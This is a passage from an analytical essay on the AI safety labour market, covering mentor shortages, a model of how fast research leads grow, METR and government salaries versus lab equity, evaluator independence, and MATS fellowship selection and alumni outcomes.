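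An April 2026 review of everything its author could find about AI safety hiring over the previous three years or so also concluded that the field has plenty of young researchers but too few senior people to mentor them. The review adds little independent support. Its author had been in the field for only four months, relied on Teichman's interviews for this point, and warned that most of the review drew heavily on MATS. The other source it cites for the point is BlueDot Impact, which also trains newcomers.

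Employers' actions are a better check. In the June count of adverts at eight AI safety organisations, 46% of open jobs had senior titles. Anthropic also offers a paid residency for technical leaders, which cleverhack lists as lasting from six weeks to six months. Employers seem to be looking for experienced people, but neither example shows how many they have failed to find.

### Why employers pass over juniors

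Suppose each new junior researcher takes up one day a week of a research lead's time. A lead with three juniors has two days left for research, and a lead with five has none. Someone who can already choose a good question and work on it alone takes up almost none of the lead's time. If the lead is fully occupied, the group may sensibly reject a promising junior even if it can afford the salary.

Employers told MATS that, even with funding, each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of supervision drops, and that growing too fast can overwhelm existing staff. They therefore hire people who need little supervision, preferably people they or trusted colleagues have already worked with. Some found a three-month fellowship project too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision.

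When a lack of supervisors limits hiring, a rejection is weaker evidence about the applicant than it seems, because the same person might get a job at a group whose leads have more time.

Internal headcount limits also stopped some larger organisations from hiring more people, though they clearly had the capacity to take them on. MATS distinguishes safety research at the frontier labs from the work of building that research into commercial models, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Labs fill these jobs mainly with their own engineers. Nobody can learn the work outside a lab, so a fellowship prepares even good fellows poorly for it.

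The April review found similar complaints about a shortage of people to run organisations. Research managers seem especially hard to find, although a good one need not be an outstanding researcher. A group without a capable head of operations may be unable to hire several researchers it could otherwise employ. Adverts for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, but employers consider almost none of them suitable. Candidates tend to have either experience or commitment to the mission, but not both. Much of this comes from anecdotes and unpublished interviews, and the reviewer found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders.

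At least one employer has hired well. METR recruited an experienced chief operating officer and a nonprofit founder, and moved some of its strongest infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs, according to its *June 2026 progress report*. But METR is well known in the field and may get first pick of the candidates, like the "premier" hospitals in the nursing model, so its success doesn't show that a little-known group could do the same.

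### How quickly the field can produce leads

If leads learn mainly by working under other leads, the number of leads limits how fast the field can grow. In an invented example, each lead supervises three juniors, who train for three years. 30% of those who finish become leads, and 10% of existing leads leave the field each year.

With 100 leads there are 300 juniors, and about 100 juniors finish each year. Thirty of them become leads and ten existing leads leave, so the next year starts with 120. In symbols, the yearly growth rate is

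g = sp/T − q

where s is the number of juniors per lead, p the share who become leads, T the years of training, and q the share of leads who leave each year. With the numbers above, g is 3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 − 0.1, or 20%, and the number of leads doubles in 3.8 years.

That is slightly optimistic, because a growing field has more juniors in their first year than in their third, so fewer than a third finish each year. Allowing for this lowers estimated growth to about 16% a year and lengthens the doubling time to 4.7 years. The table uses the simpler formula and changes one number at a time.

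| Change to the invented example | Growth in leads per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3.8 |
| Training takes two years | 35% | 2.3 |
| Each lead supervises four juniors | 30% | 2.6 |
| 40% of juniors become leads | 30% | 2.6 |
| 5% of leads leave each year | 25% | 3.1 |
| Each lead supervises two juniors | 10% | 7.3 |
| 20% of juniors become leads | 10% | 7.3 |
| Training takes five years | 8% | 9.0 |

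The length of training matters most. Shortening it by a third adds 15 percentage points to growth, whereas raising either the number of juniors per lead or their success rate by a third adds ten. Even halving departures adds only five. The success rate may be the hardest of these numbers to know in advance, and a wrong guess could matter a great deal. If only 10% of juniors became leads, the new leads would only replace those who left.

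The formula does not include the number of fellows. If the 600 technical staff in the 2025 headcount were divided as in the example, 150 leads would be supervising 450 juniors. Over the next year, 150 juniors would finish and 30 additional leads would take on three each, opening 240 places for new juniors. Doubling the number of fellows, already above 2,000 a year, would mostly double the competition for those places. It would produce more leads only if it let employers pick people more likely to become leads.

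When employers hire only people who need little supervision, the number of people who can supervise grows more slowly. If every lead took two juniors instead of three, the number of leads would take 7.3 years to double. Cybersecurity employers have created the same problem by leaving the training to one another.

Recruiting experienced people from other fields avoids much of the delay. If outsiders added 10% to the number of leads each year, growth in the example would rise from 20% to 30%, the same increase as adding one junior per lead. In 2024, yams and colleagues thought that a strong experimental researcher from outside might need six months or more to learn the specialised parts of the work. That is far less than three years, although the newcomer might still not be ready to lead.

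New laws could make the delay more serious. Irwin warns that training enough people for independent auditing bodies may take longer than many realise. If a new law raised the number of leads the field needed from 100 to 200 within two years, training at the rate in the example would supply only 44 of the extra 100. The auditors would have to recruit the rest from other professions or lower their standards.

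### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

The 2024 interviews also covered what kind of researcher employers wanted. yams and colleagues divided people into three types but admitted that experienced researchers often fit more than one.

Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. Connectors link theory with experiments and come up with new lines of research. Paul Christiano, one example, is known for original ideas about how to align AI. Connectors usually also have the technical knowledge to design and run experiments. Amplifiers know enough to do useful research but are best at managing people, running projects or explaining the work.

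In 2024, most employers wanted Iterators. Safety teams at the frontier labs had a long backlog of experiments, and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Small research groups, usually founded by a Connector to pursue one idea, did not need another person with a different idea. One interviewee complained of "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas." Yet many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes. Funders of independent researchers said they had enough talented applicants but wanted more of them to work on established research directions.

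Groups with fewer than ten staff rarely needed Amplifiers, but they needed them badly by the time they had about 20. A lack of ability seems an unlikely cause, because yams and colleagues considered people with such skills plentiful in the wider economy and said organisations often successfully hired those with little background in AI safety. Still, too few were arriving from other fields, and too few researchers were moving into management. Better recruitment or pay might solve that problem and also ease the shortage of supervisors, since a lead who hands project plans and weekly check-ins to an Amplifier may have time for a fourth junior.

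By late 2025 employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. They thought AI would take over much of the day-to-day experimental work. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS said it had not formally checked. Its impression was that the types were still useful but labs now wanted Iterators with exceptional research taste, or people who were part Iterator and part Connector. Research taste here means the ability to spot promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance.

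The forecast is not strong evidence. Even if the 23 interviewees were a random sample of technical employers, a majority of 12 would be consistent with anything from about a third to about 70% of all such employers sharing the view. The interviewees in 2024 had not agreed about future needs at all. Training a Connector also takes a long time and produces few visible results along the way, so the market may have changed again by the time programmes that respond to the forecast have trained people for it.

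### AI tools and the bar for juniors

Some teams at frontier labs told MATS that AI had "completely changed" how they worked within three years. They were starting to use agents that could build entire software features. Interviewees said senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed badly designed code and could explain how to fix it. Juniors often accepted such code, and someone later had to rewrite it. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years.

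This is an impression from managers, and better tools might narrow the gap between junior and senior researchers. The impression combines two claims, that AI reduces the work of carrying out research and that it doesn't yet replace the judgement needed to direct it. METR has recent evidence on both.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The result shows how quickly the time needed for this kind of work can fall, but not whether juniors or seniors benefit more, because the task had a clear measure of success and the pilot compared two models.

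Designing an evaluation requires more judgement. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR employees considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

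These results support the employers' view that research taste is still scarce. They don't show that junior researchers have it, since METR's staff might have rejected many juniors' designs too. A junior who used to be useful for running other people's experiments may now have to design good ones, even if neither the junior nor the model can do that reliably.

Models are also improving at evaluation design. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than what METR would use. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. But someone who starts three years of training now can't safely assume that models will still be bad at designing evaluations when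 they finish.

AI could also change how many leads the field produces. If leads gave most of the experimental work to agents and supervised only one junior each, the number of leads in the invented example would stop growing. But agents could instead speed up training. Iterators develop research taste by running many experiments and seeing the results, so a junior who can run five times as many might learn faster. Shortening the training from three years to two would nearly double the growth rate. The outcome depends on whether employers use the time agents save to teach juniors or to do without them.

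### What a hire is worth

In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders of organisations in effective altruism, in effect asking how much money their organisation would want in return for losing a recent hire for three years. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and it has supplied many of AI safety's staff and donors. For senior hires, the average answers were in the millions of dollars. In a 2024 survey for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of the movement's leaders, respondents expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit for. These surveys covered organisations working on many causes, so they are limited evidence about AI safety in particular.

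Suppose a research group would want $3 million in compensation for losing a research lead for three years. The lead is then worth $1 million a year to the group. If the lead's salary is $200,000, the group could apparently double it and still come out far ahead, so it seems strange that the group would complain of a shortage and not raise pay.

Part of the explanation is that the question was about people who had already been hired. An employer knows how good these people are, and would lose work in progress and months of a colleague's time if it had to replace them. It is less sure how good a new candidate will be. If one senior hire in four is worth $1 million a year and the other three add nothing overall, the average hire is worth $250,000. An employer that thinks this way has little reason to offer much more than $200,000, and would gain more from a better way of telling candidates apart.

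A nonprofit also earns no revenue from the good its researchers do, so it can raise a lead's salary only if a donor agrees. Even then, it may have to raise existing staff's pay too, as in the monopsony example.

Higher pay may also fail to produce more leads soon. If the field has 150 of them and training another takes years, a group that doubles its offer will probably hire a lead from another group, leaving that group with the vacancy. This reply best fits what employers told MATS about supervision. It is less convincing for the frontier labs, which could try to attract senior researchers from capabilities work or universities.

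Or the employers may not mean the figures literally. Nobody was offering them $3 million, so they gave up nothing by naming a large sum. A better test would be whether a group has turned down a large donation to keep someone. In any case, a wide gap between what staff are worth and what they earn may reflect employers' power to hold down pay, as Sullivan argued for nurses, rather than a shortage.

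Employers could also pay more for supervision. According to the April review, leading an AI safety organisation often brings no more reward than technical research, despite the extra risk and responsibility. In most companies, people compete for management jobs because those jobs bring higher pay and status. If some researchers could supervise well but would rather do their own research, paying them more to take on juniors might produce more supervisors without three years of training.

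## Evidence from pay: nonprofits, governments and frontier labs

If good staff are worth far more than their salaries, an employer that is short of them should offer more. METR appears to have done this. It advertises salaries of half a million dollars, which is very high for a nonprofit, but its founder says it still cannot find enough people.

### METR's half-million-dollar vacancies

Business Insider visited METR's office in Berkeley in July 2026. According to 金融界, which summarised the resulting article on 3 August, METR had 35 staff and was advertising jobs at up to $503,000 a year. Barnes said she would ideally make the team many times larger and that METR could raise the money, but there were too few people to hire. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the lack of people already limited the questions the team could study, and wanted the whole field to be ten times its size.

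Parikh described a need-based gap, but Barnes made a stronger claim because she said the money was available. Her claim seems to rule out both low pay and a lack of funded posts, although Chris Painter, METR's president, told Business Insider that METR has no equity to offer, even though its salaries are close to the companies'. He thought more lab employees might join METR if a clear system of regulation emerged, and that the field could then grow very quickly. Painter evidently believes that plenty of people could do the work and that many of them are at the labs.

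The $503,000 figure comes from an advert for researchers that METR (2026) first posted in March, with a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116. METR says it may pay "much higher" for very experienced and exceptional people, so the figure isn't a ceiling. METR had merged its adverts for engineers, scientists and research leads into this one, so the range covers people at very different career stages and the top of it isn't typical pay. A separate advert for an infrastructure engineer, which requires at least eight years' experience with cloud systems, lists pay up to $428,581.

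METR also said its hiring had gone well that spring, so people were accepting its offers. Its workload may simply have grown faster than its staff. In an online discussion some time before METR began placing researchers inside labs, someone from METR argued that outside evaluation was limited more by the labs' willingness to share access and information than by METR's own capacity. Four labs have since given METR access to their internal models. Each new kind of access gives evaluators more to examine, so a team that was once waiting for permission can quickly run short of staff, which is how a dynamic shortage would begin.

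One of METR's later adverts fits that account well. In late August METR published a report on the Hugging Face incident, and within a week it was advertising for someone to investigate future incidents. The job, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, pays $402,048 to $578,583, with a minimum 41% higher than for METR's other researchers. The person hired will work inside a lab for up to several weeks at a time, probably with one to four colleagues, using tens of thousands of logged actions to reconstruct what AI agents did.

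Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, mocked the salary and the idea that an investigator who depends on a lab for access can be independent. He also pointed out that, in the same week, METR disclosed that someone had used a stolen key to run up about $600,000 in computing credits over three weeks without anyone noticing. That is more than a year's pay at the top of the range. Even so, an employer that raises its offer this much for one skill probably needs it.

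### What the employers offer

California has required most employers to state a salary range in job adverts since 2023, which makes posted pay easy to find. Governments publish their pay scales too. California's ranges don't have to include equity or bonuses, and few people are hired at the top of them. Lab equity is the hardest part of pay to find, since companies usually disclose it only to the person they want to hire.

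The table gives salaries, excluding equity, for technical jobs and one executive post. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, is the counterpart to UK AISI. The Israeli figures come from Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026), which reported what companies there were offering sought-after capabilities researchers.

| Date | Employer and job | Salary a year | Equity |
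|---|---|---|---|
| About 2023–24 | METR, research engineer | $180,000–$420,000 | No |
| Spring 2026 | METR, researcher | $285,548–$503,116 | No |
| August 2026 | METR, cyberforensics | $402,048–$578,583 | No |
| 2025 | UK AISI, technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 (about $85,000–$190,000) | No |
| 2025 | CAISI, career staff | Up to $195,200 | No |
| 2024 | EU AI Office, technology specialist | From about €48,000, before allowances | No |
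| December 2025 | OpenAI, head of preparedness | $555,000 | Yes |
| September 2026 | Globes, AI researchers in Israel | NIS 600,000–1,080,000 | Options |

The jobs are only roughly comparable. OpenAI's head of preparedness leads the company's work on severe risks, so $555,000 is an executive's salary. An ordinary safety researcher at a lab may well earn less in cash than METR's maximum. The government figures are a year or two older than most of the others. EU staff pay no national income tax on their salaries, and many get an allowance for living abroad, so the AI Office's offer is better than it looks, though still far below METR's.

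The table can't show whether labs pay safety researchers less than capabilities researchers of the same ability. A large difference in ordinary salaries would be hard to sustain, because safety researchers could move to a capabilities team at the same lab. The exceptions are at the top of the pay scale. In 2025 newspapers reported that Meta had offered a few capabilities researchers packages worth more than $100 million, mostly in shares, and no safety employer is known to have offered anything similar.

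METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" on its careers page, and it also offers a retirement contribution of up to 8% of salary. Its pay seems to fall below the labs' only when equity is included.

### Four years with and without equity

In an invented example, a researcher has offers from METR and a frontier lab. Both pay a salary of $400,000 a year with no raises. The lab also grants shares worth $1.6 million on the day the researcher starts. A quarter of the shares vest, or become the researcher's property, at the end of each year. The example assumes that the researcher can sell shares as soon as they vest, and it ignores tax, bonuses and further grants. After four years, METR has paid $1.6 million, and the lab's total depends on its share price.

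| Share price | Value of shares as they vest | Lab's four-year total | METR's total as a share of the lab's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 30% a year | $3.2 million | $4.8 million | 33% |
| Stays the same | $1.6 million | $3.2 million | 50% |
| Halves in the first year, then stays there | $0.8 million | $2.4 million | 67% |
| Falls to nothing in the first year | $0 | $1.6 million | 100% |

To match the lab, METR would have to pay $800,000 a year if the share price stayed the same, and about $1.2 million if it rose by 30% a year. The example's stock grant of $400,000 a year may be modest. The Wall Street Journal calculated in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay came to about $1.5 million per employee that year. That average includes executives and some very large awards, and it measures an accounting charge rather than money employees received, but it suggests that the example doesn't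 overstate the stock an experienced researcher at a successful lab would get.

Most candidates would value the shares at less than their nominal price. According to Globes, what start-up employees gain from options depends on the company's success, the terms and whether they can sell. A cautious researcher might treat the $1.6 million as worth $1 million in cash, and METR would then need to offer $650,000. That is above even the cyberforensics range, though METR might agree to it for someone exceptional.

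Equity also makes it harder to recruit people who already work at a lab. Suppose the researcher in the example took the lab job and wants to leave after two years. Leaving would mean giving up $800,000 in unvested shares if the share price has not changed, or about $1.35 million if it has risen by 30% a year. The better a lab does, the more its staff lose by moving to a nonprofit, and the labs have been doing very well. But with that growth, the researcher would also have received about $1.2 million from vested shares. Someone with that much money can afford to care less about the next salary, so a boom may also produce a few experienced people who will take METR's offer.

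If METR matched the shares with cash and had to give its 35 existing staff the same raise, an extra $400,000 each would cost $14 million a year, not counting new hires.

### Has safety pay risen?

Blank and Stigler's test for a shortage is whether pay in an occupation has risen relative to pay elsewhere. There is no pay series for AI safety researchers, but METR's old adverts provide a rough one. An apparently earlier copy of METR's March advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, gives a range of $250,000 to $450,000, the same as in an earlier METR advert for research leads. METR therefore seems to have raised the minimum by 14% and the maximum by 12% within a few months, which is a large increase given that American employers usually raise pay by 3 or 4% a year.

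The rise looks bigger over a longer period. METR's current minimum salary is 59% higher than the $180,000 minimum it advertised in about 2023–24, though the maximum has risen by only 20%. Part of the increase in the minimum probably reflects a decision to hire more experienced people, rather than higher pay for the same experience.

Comparing current pay with another old advert gives the opposite result. METR once offered $209,000 to $555,000 for a similar job, and the maximum is now 9% lower. The change in the maximum therefore depends on which of the two old adverts is used, much as the result in the engineers' dispute of the 1950s depended on the choice of starting year. The current minimum, however, is higher than in any of the earlier adverts.

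The choice of comparison matters even more. METR's pay has probably risen relative to software engineering, while many technology companies have been hiring fewer people. It may well have fallen relative to capabilities work, because rising lab share prices increase the pay of everyone who holds shares, and METR's staff hold none. A general notice that METR first posted in January 2023 calls its pay competitive with technology jobs in the Bay Area, excluding equity. Its careers page now compares its pay with that at the top AI labs. METR had to start comparing itself with these better-paying employers, presumably because its candidates were considering them too.

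By the original test, METR's part of the market shows signs of a shortage. But METR is one employer with 35 staff, and among the best-known and best-funded outside the labs, so it can't represent the field. Smaller nonprofits may not have raised pay because they can't, as is often the case for government employers.

### Where public pay scales stop

METR's lowest researcher salary in 2026 is 46% higher than the most an ordinary career employee at CAISI could earn in 2025. US federal law sets that limit by tying the top of the normal pay scale to the salaries of senior political appointees, so an agency director cannot offer more, even with unfilled posts and a generous budget.

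In Arrow and Capron's model, rising pay eventually stops a shortage from growing. Once pay reaches a legal ceiling, it can't rise any further, and the shortage grows if demand keeps growing. A government agency at that ceiling may still report few vacancies if it borrows staff from universities and contractors.

UK AISI partly overcomes the limits of civil service pay scales by adding an allowance for technical skills to a normal civil service salary. In its 2025 adverts, the allowance made up about half of the top package of £145,000. That is a high salary in London outside finance and the largest technology companies, and it comes with a civil service pension. The top package is about two-thirds of METR's minimum, although the cost of living is higher in the Bay Area.

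UK AISI has nevertheless recruited well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector. It was the largest dedicated evaluator in the 2025 headcount, with about 50 technical staff. If low pay alone explained vacancies, UK AISI should have had far more trouble hiring than METR, which offers at least twice as much for many jobs.

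Part of the explanation may be that UK AISI hires in London, where fewer frontier labs compete for staff. Another part may be that a government institute offers things money can't easily buy, such as influence over policy and early access to unreleased models. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so early access depends on the labs' goodwill.

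Public pay limits could soon matter more. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, told Irwin that they were working on a bill to establish independent auditors of AI companies. The government would do some of the work itself while the auditors built up their staff. In those years, when qualified people would be hardest to find, it would have to hire from the same small group as METR and the labs, and its highest salaries would be below METR's minimum.

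### How much pay people will give up

Compensating differentials, the pay people give up for a job's other attractions, are hard to measure because able people tend to get jobs that are better in every way. For example, comparing professors with factory workers would suggest that interesting work raises pay.

The economist Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing job offers made to the same person, so differences in ability between people didn't affect the comparison. He asked biologists finishing postdoctoral positions about all their job offers, including those they turned down. Some employers let their scientists publish research and take part in the wider scientific community, and others did not.

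Suppose an outstanding biologist has an offer of $120,000 from a company that allows publication and $150,000 from one that doesn't. A weaker biologist has offers of $80,000 and $100,000 from similar companies. Each would have to give up 20% to publish. But if the outstanding biologist chooses to publish and the weaker one takes the higher salary, they earn $120,000 and $100,000 respectively. A salary survey would then show that scientists who publish earn 20% more.

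In simplified form, Stern estimated

log W = a + bS

where W is the salary offered, S is 1 if the employer lets the scientist take part in open science and 0 if not, and a is different for each person. The number b is the effect of science on pay for a given person. Without the separate a for each person, the link between science and pay was weak or even positive. With it, b was negative, and offers from employers that supported science were about 25% lower.

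The 25% is the net result of two effects. Scientists like doing science, which lets employers pay them less, but employers may also gain from having scientists who keep up with research, and so be willing to pay more. Biologists could therefore have been willing to give up more than 25%. The study gives only a rough idea of what to expect in AI safety, because it covers a small group of biologists and publishing papers isn't the same as trying to prevent a catastrophe.

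In the four-year example, the lab's offer was worth $800,000 a year if the share price stayed the same. A researcher willing to give up 25% to work at METR would need $600,000. METR's published pay ranges don't reach that figure, so it can recruit only people who would give up more than Stern's biologists did, or people without such an offer. It has evidently found enough of them to staff a group of 35. To make the team many times larger, as Barnes would like, METR would have to attract people who care less about its mission, and each further hire would probably cost more than the last.

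The labs offer attractions besides pay. Globes reports that AI researchers often choose an employer for the problems they would work on, the computing resources and the colleagues they can learn from. These are close to what Stern's biologists accepted lower pay for, and the labs have more of them than any nonprofit. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier 2026), written with Bharat Chandar of Stanford, notes that lab staff can use models months before the public can. A researcher who moves to a nonprofit may therefore give up both pay and better working conditions.

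Someone who wants to prevent AI disasters can work on a lab's safety team instead of at a nonprofit, and receive equity as well. Unlike any lab, METR and UK AISI can offer independence and the chance to report bad results without asking the company's permission. METR's placements inside labs may help more than a raise would, because they give its staff some of the access they would otherwise have to join a lab to get.

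Belief in the mission probably can't make up for lower pay for most experienced staff. A 25-year-old choosing between a fellowship and a start-up might give up $50,000. A research lead at a lab might give up $400,000 a year or more, and may have a mortgage and children in Berkeley. Most people won't do that for long, however much they care. People who have already made a fortune from shares are an exception, but an employer can't rely on hiring them to grow.

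### Would higher pay bring anyone new?

Higher pay at METR might only draw researchers away from other safety groups, and METR's staff and critics have argued about whether this is already happening. In an online discussion, one of METR's leaders denied that the organisation had hired much of the field's experienced talent, saying that only two or three of its current employees had been working full-time in technical AI safety when it hired them. The leader said METR tracks this because it doesn't want to take people away from other good work.

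A critic went through METR's staff page and recognised about half the names as people who had spent four to eight years around AI safety. The critic thought they would probably have been doing related work if METR had not existed. METR's leader answered that most of these people had not held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. For example, METR had hired one straight from an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science.

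Both could be right about the facts, because they were counting different things. METR seems to have taken few experienced technical researchers, but it took more people if the count includes anyone who might have helped the cause, such as good organisers and communicators. The critic cared more about this wider group and considered technical safety work one of the less valuable uses of an extra person. Few employers would agree, though several told MATS that they were short of people to run organisations.

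METR's leader and the critic agreed that Anthropic, unlike METR, had greatly reduced the number of experienced people available elsewhere. METR's leader named 30 Anthropic staff from memory who had already worked on technical safety for years at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, universities or nonprofits, and expected to be wrong about roughly two of them. The dedicated evaluators had only about 100 technical staff between them in the 2025 headcount, so 30 experienced people would have made a great difference to them.

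METR's cyberforensics job shows how higher pay can bring new people into AI safety. Candidates must have investigated severe security breaches and understand how frontier models are trained and deployed, but experience with incidents involving AI agents is optional. Someone who joins METR from a bank's security team leaves no vacancy in AI safety, but METR has to pay well to hire them because the bank also pays well.

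Painter prefers yet another source of recruits. A researcher who comes to METR from capabilities work adds to the number of safety researchers, whereas one who comes from a lab's safety team adds to it only if the lab hires a replacement. The labs are probably in the best position to do that, because they can pay and already fill some safety jobs with their own engineers. A move from a lab's safety team to METR could therefore increase the total if someone from capabilities work fills the vacancy.

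### Leaving the labs

Some people will not work at a frontier lab for any salary. Frazier and Chandar watched friends and colleagues leave Stanford and the University of Texas for the labs and chose not to follow. They worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern AI if the people who understand it best all work for the companies. Others object to helping the labs build more powerful models. A nonprofit can hire such people without matching lab pay, at whatever salary they could get outside the industry.

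The number of people who feel this way may be growing. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has also made the case for senior posts outside the labs. The institute's *Current openings* page has eight listings, including an engineering lead, a workstream lead and a senior software engineer. At least four, including one for a research director, are general invitations to express interest, so they may not be funded vacancies. Still, the page suggests that a senior researcher who left a lab would have somewhere to apply.

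Whether such moves help depends on what the person was doing at the lab. A researcher who can change how a company trains its models may prevent more harm there than by testing the finished product from outside, while one whose advice the company ignores gives up less influence by leaving. Appeals to conscience also work best on the people who care most about safety, and the labs may replace them with people who care less.

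Movement between labs and evaluators also raises doubts about the evaluators' independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. An Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating what models can do.

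METR and other evaluators have tried to keep evaluations independent through a common standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his satirical example, a company offers an evaluator four times his salary, plus equity, while he is still evaluating its model. The pay gap is large enough that an evaluator on a government salary could plausibly receive such an offer, and would know that a harsh report might put it at risk.

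Stricter rules would make evaluations more credible but would reduce the number of people allowed to do them. A one-year ban on assessing a former employer would exclude few people, since a researcher from Anthropic could work on OpenAI's models in the meantime. A rule against owning shares in any AI company would exclude more. Many lab employees hold shares that they can't freely sell, so they would have to give them up or not become evaluators. A milder rule would let them keep the shares but put someone else in control of them, though the evaluator would still know that a bad report could lower the shares' value.

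Evaluators could also recruit from professions that have no ties to the labs. Curi mentions that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its staff would have fewer conflicts of interest over lab equity, and many will have worked to a regulator's or client's deadline. They would need time to learn how frontier models behave, and METR would have to offer enough to attract them, but it wouldn't have to compete with unvested Anthropic shares.

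## What happens to people who apply

Higher pay would bring in some experienced outsiders, but most newcomers apply without an established record, and programmes and employers reject nearly all of them. Some of those rejections are correct. The number of mistakes depends on how well selection works, and the most detailed evidence on that comes from MATS.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

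For its summer 2026 round, MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants.

| Stage reached | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Scored high enough for mentors to review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

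The largest cut came before mentors reviewed anyone, when a language model scored the applications against a rubric. That step removed 1,187 people, more than half of all applicants. Later, mentors ranked 63 people who went on a waiting list instead of getting an offer.

Other programmes are harder to get into. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship in London, accepts around 3% of applicants and estimates that similar programmes accept 1 to 5%. cleverhack repeats estimates that Anthropic's fellowship accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications and that part-time remote programmes accept about 20%. The April review of AI safety hiring found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3%, but the data behind this finding are unpublished.

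These rates depend on who counts as an applicant. In summer 2025 MATS accepted 4.3% of people who began an application and about 7% of those who finished. The trend is unclear. MATS has become far more selective since 2022, when it accepted a third of applicants, but Pivotal guesses that rates across the field stayed roughly constant over about two years because programmes grew along with interest. Pivotal's own places rose from 15 in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

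The share of applicants who get a place somewhere can be much higher than the acceptance rate at any one programme. If the same 2,000 people all applied to eight programmes with 60 places each, every programme would accept 3%, but up to 480 people, or 24%, would get a place. Applying to all eight would take a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, one applicant, yeedrag (2025), recorded spending 22 hours on a single MATS application, including 13 on questions from particular mentors, and got no offer. If all 2,203 summer applicants had spent just the four hours that yeedrag spent on the general form, together they would have spent the equivalent of more than four years of full-time work.

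Many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, according to the April review. At least a few policy fellowships do the same. Either the remaining applicants aren't good enough, or application reviewers can't tell which of them are.

A lack of mentors doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told Haimes, the host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that 275 people had applied to mentor in a summer round and MATS had rejected about 80%. He thought at least 100 of those rejected met its standard, and he refers such people to other programmes. Kidd still considers mentorship the field's main bottleneck. Both could be true if many researchers can supervise a fellow for three months but few can take on a junior researcher permanently.

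Employers rarely publish the number of applications per job. The best figures are anecdotal, and they concern operations jobs more than research.

### Where fellows end up

MATS says that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded an organisation or company in the field. If that is right, most people who get through its selection go on to work in the field.

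An older survey, MATS (2024), found that 78% of respondents said they were working on alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. But only 49% had a job or an internship, and 29% were working on alignment independently, which may mean on a grant, on savings or with no income at all. The 72 respondents were 46% of the about 157 alumni from the first four rounds. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other alumni were, to 90%, if all of them were. People with good news are more likely to reply, so 78% is probably too high.

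A separate compilation avoids the problem of non-response by using public profiles. It covers 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, ERA and Pivotal, and also arrives at about 80%, with about 4.5% at frontier labs outside the safety teams. But it was compiled quickly, with AI tools and without a formal definition of working in AI safety. Including current fellows may have raised the 80% figure, and people who left the field may no longer mention a fellowship on their profiles.

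The compilation is more useful on repeated fellowships. About 11% of fellows did another one afterwards (7% at MATS and 20% at ERA). This is some evidence that people are waiting in training because nobody hires them, though a second fellowship can also be a sensible way to finish learning.

The two 80% figures may not hold for the 2,000 to 2,500 fellowships finishing this year, because many of those are at shorter or less selective programmes and the earlier alumni faced less competition for each job.

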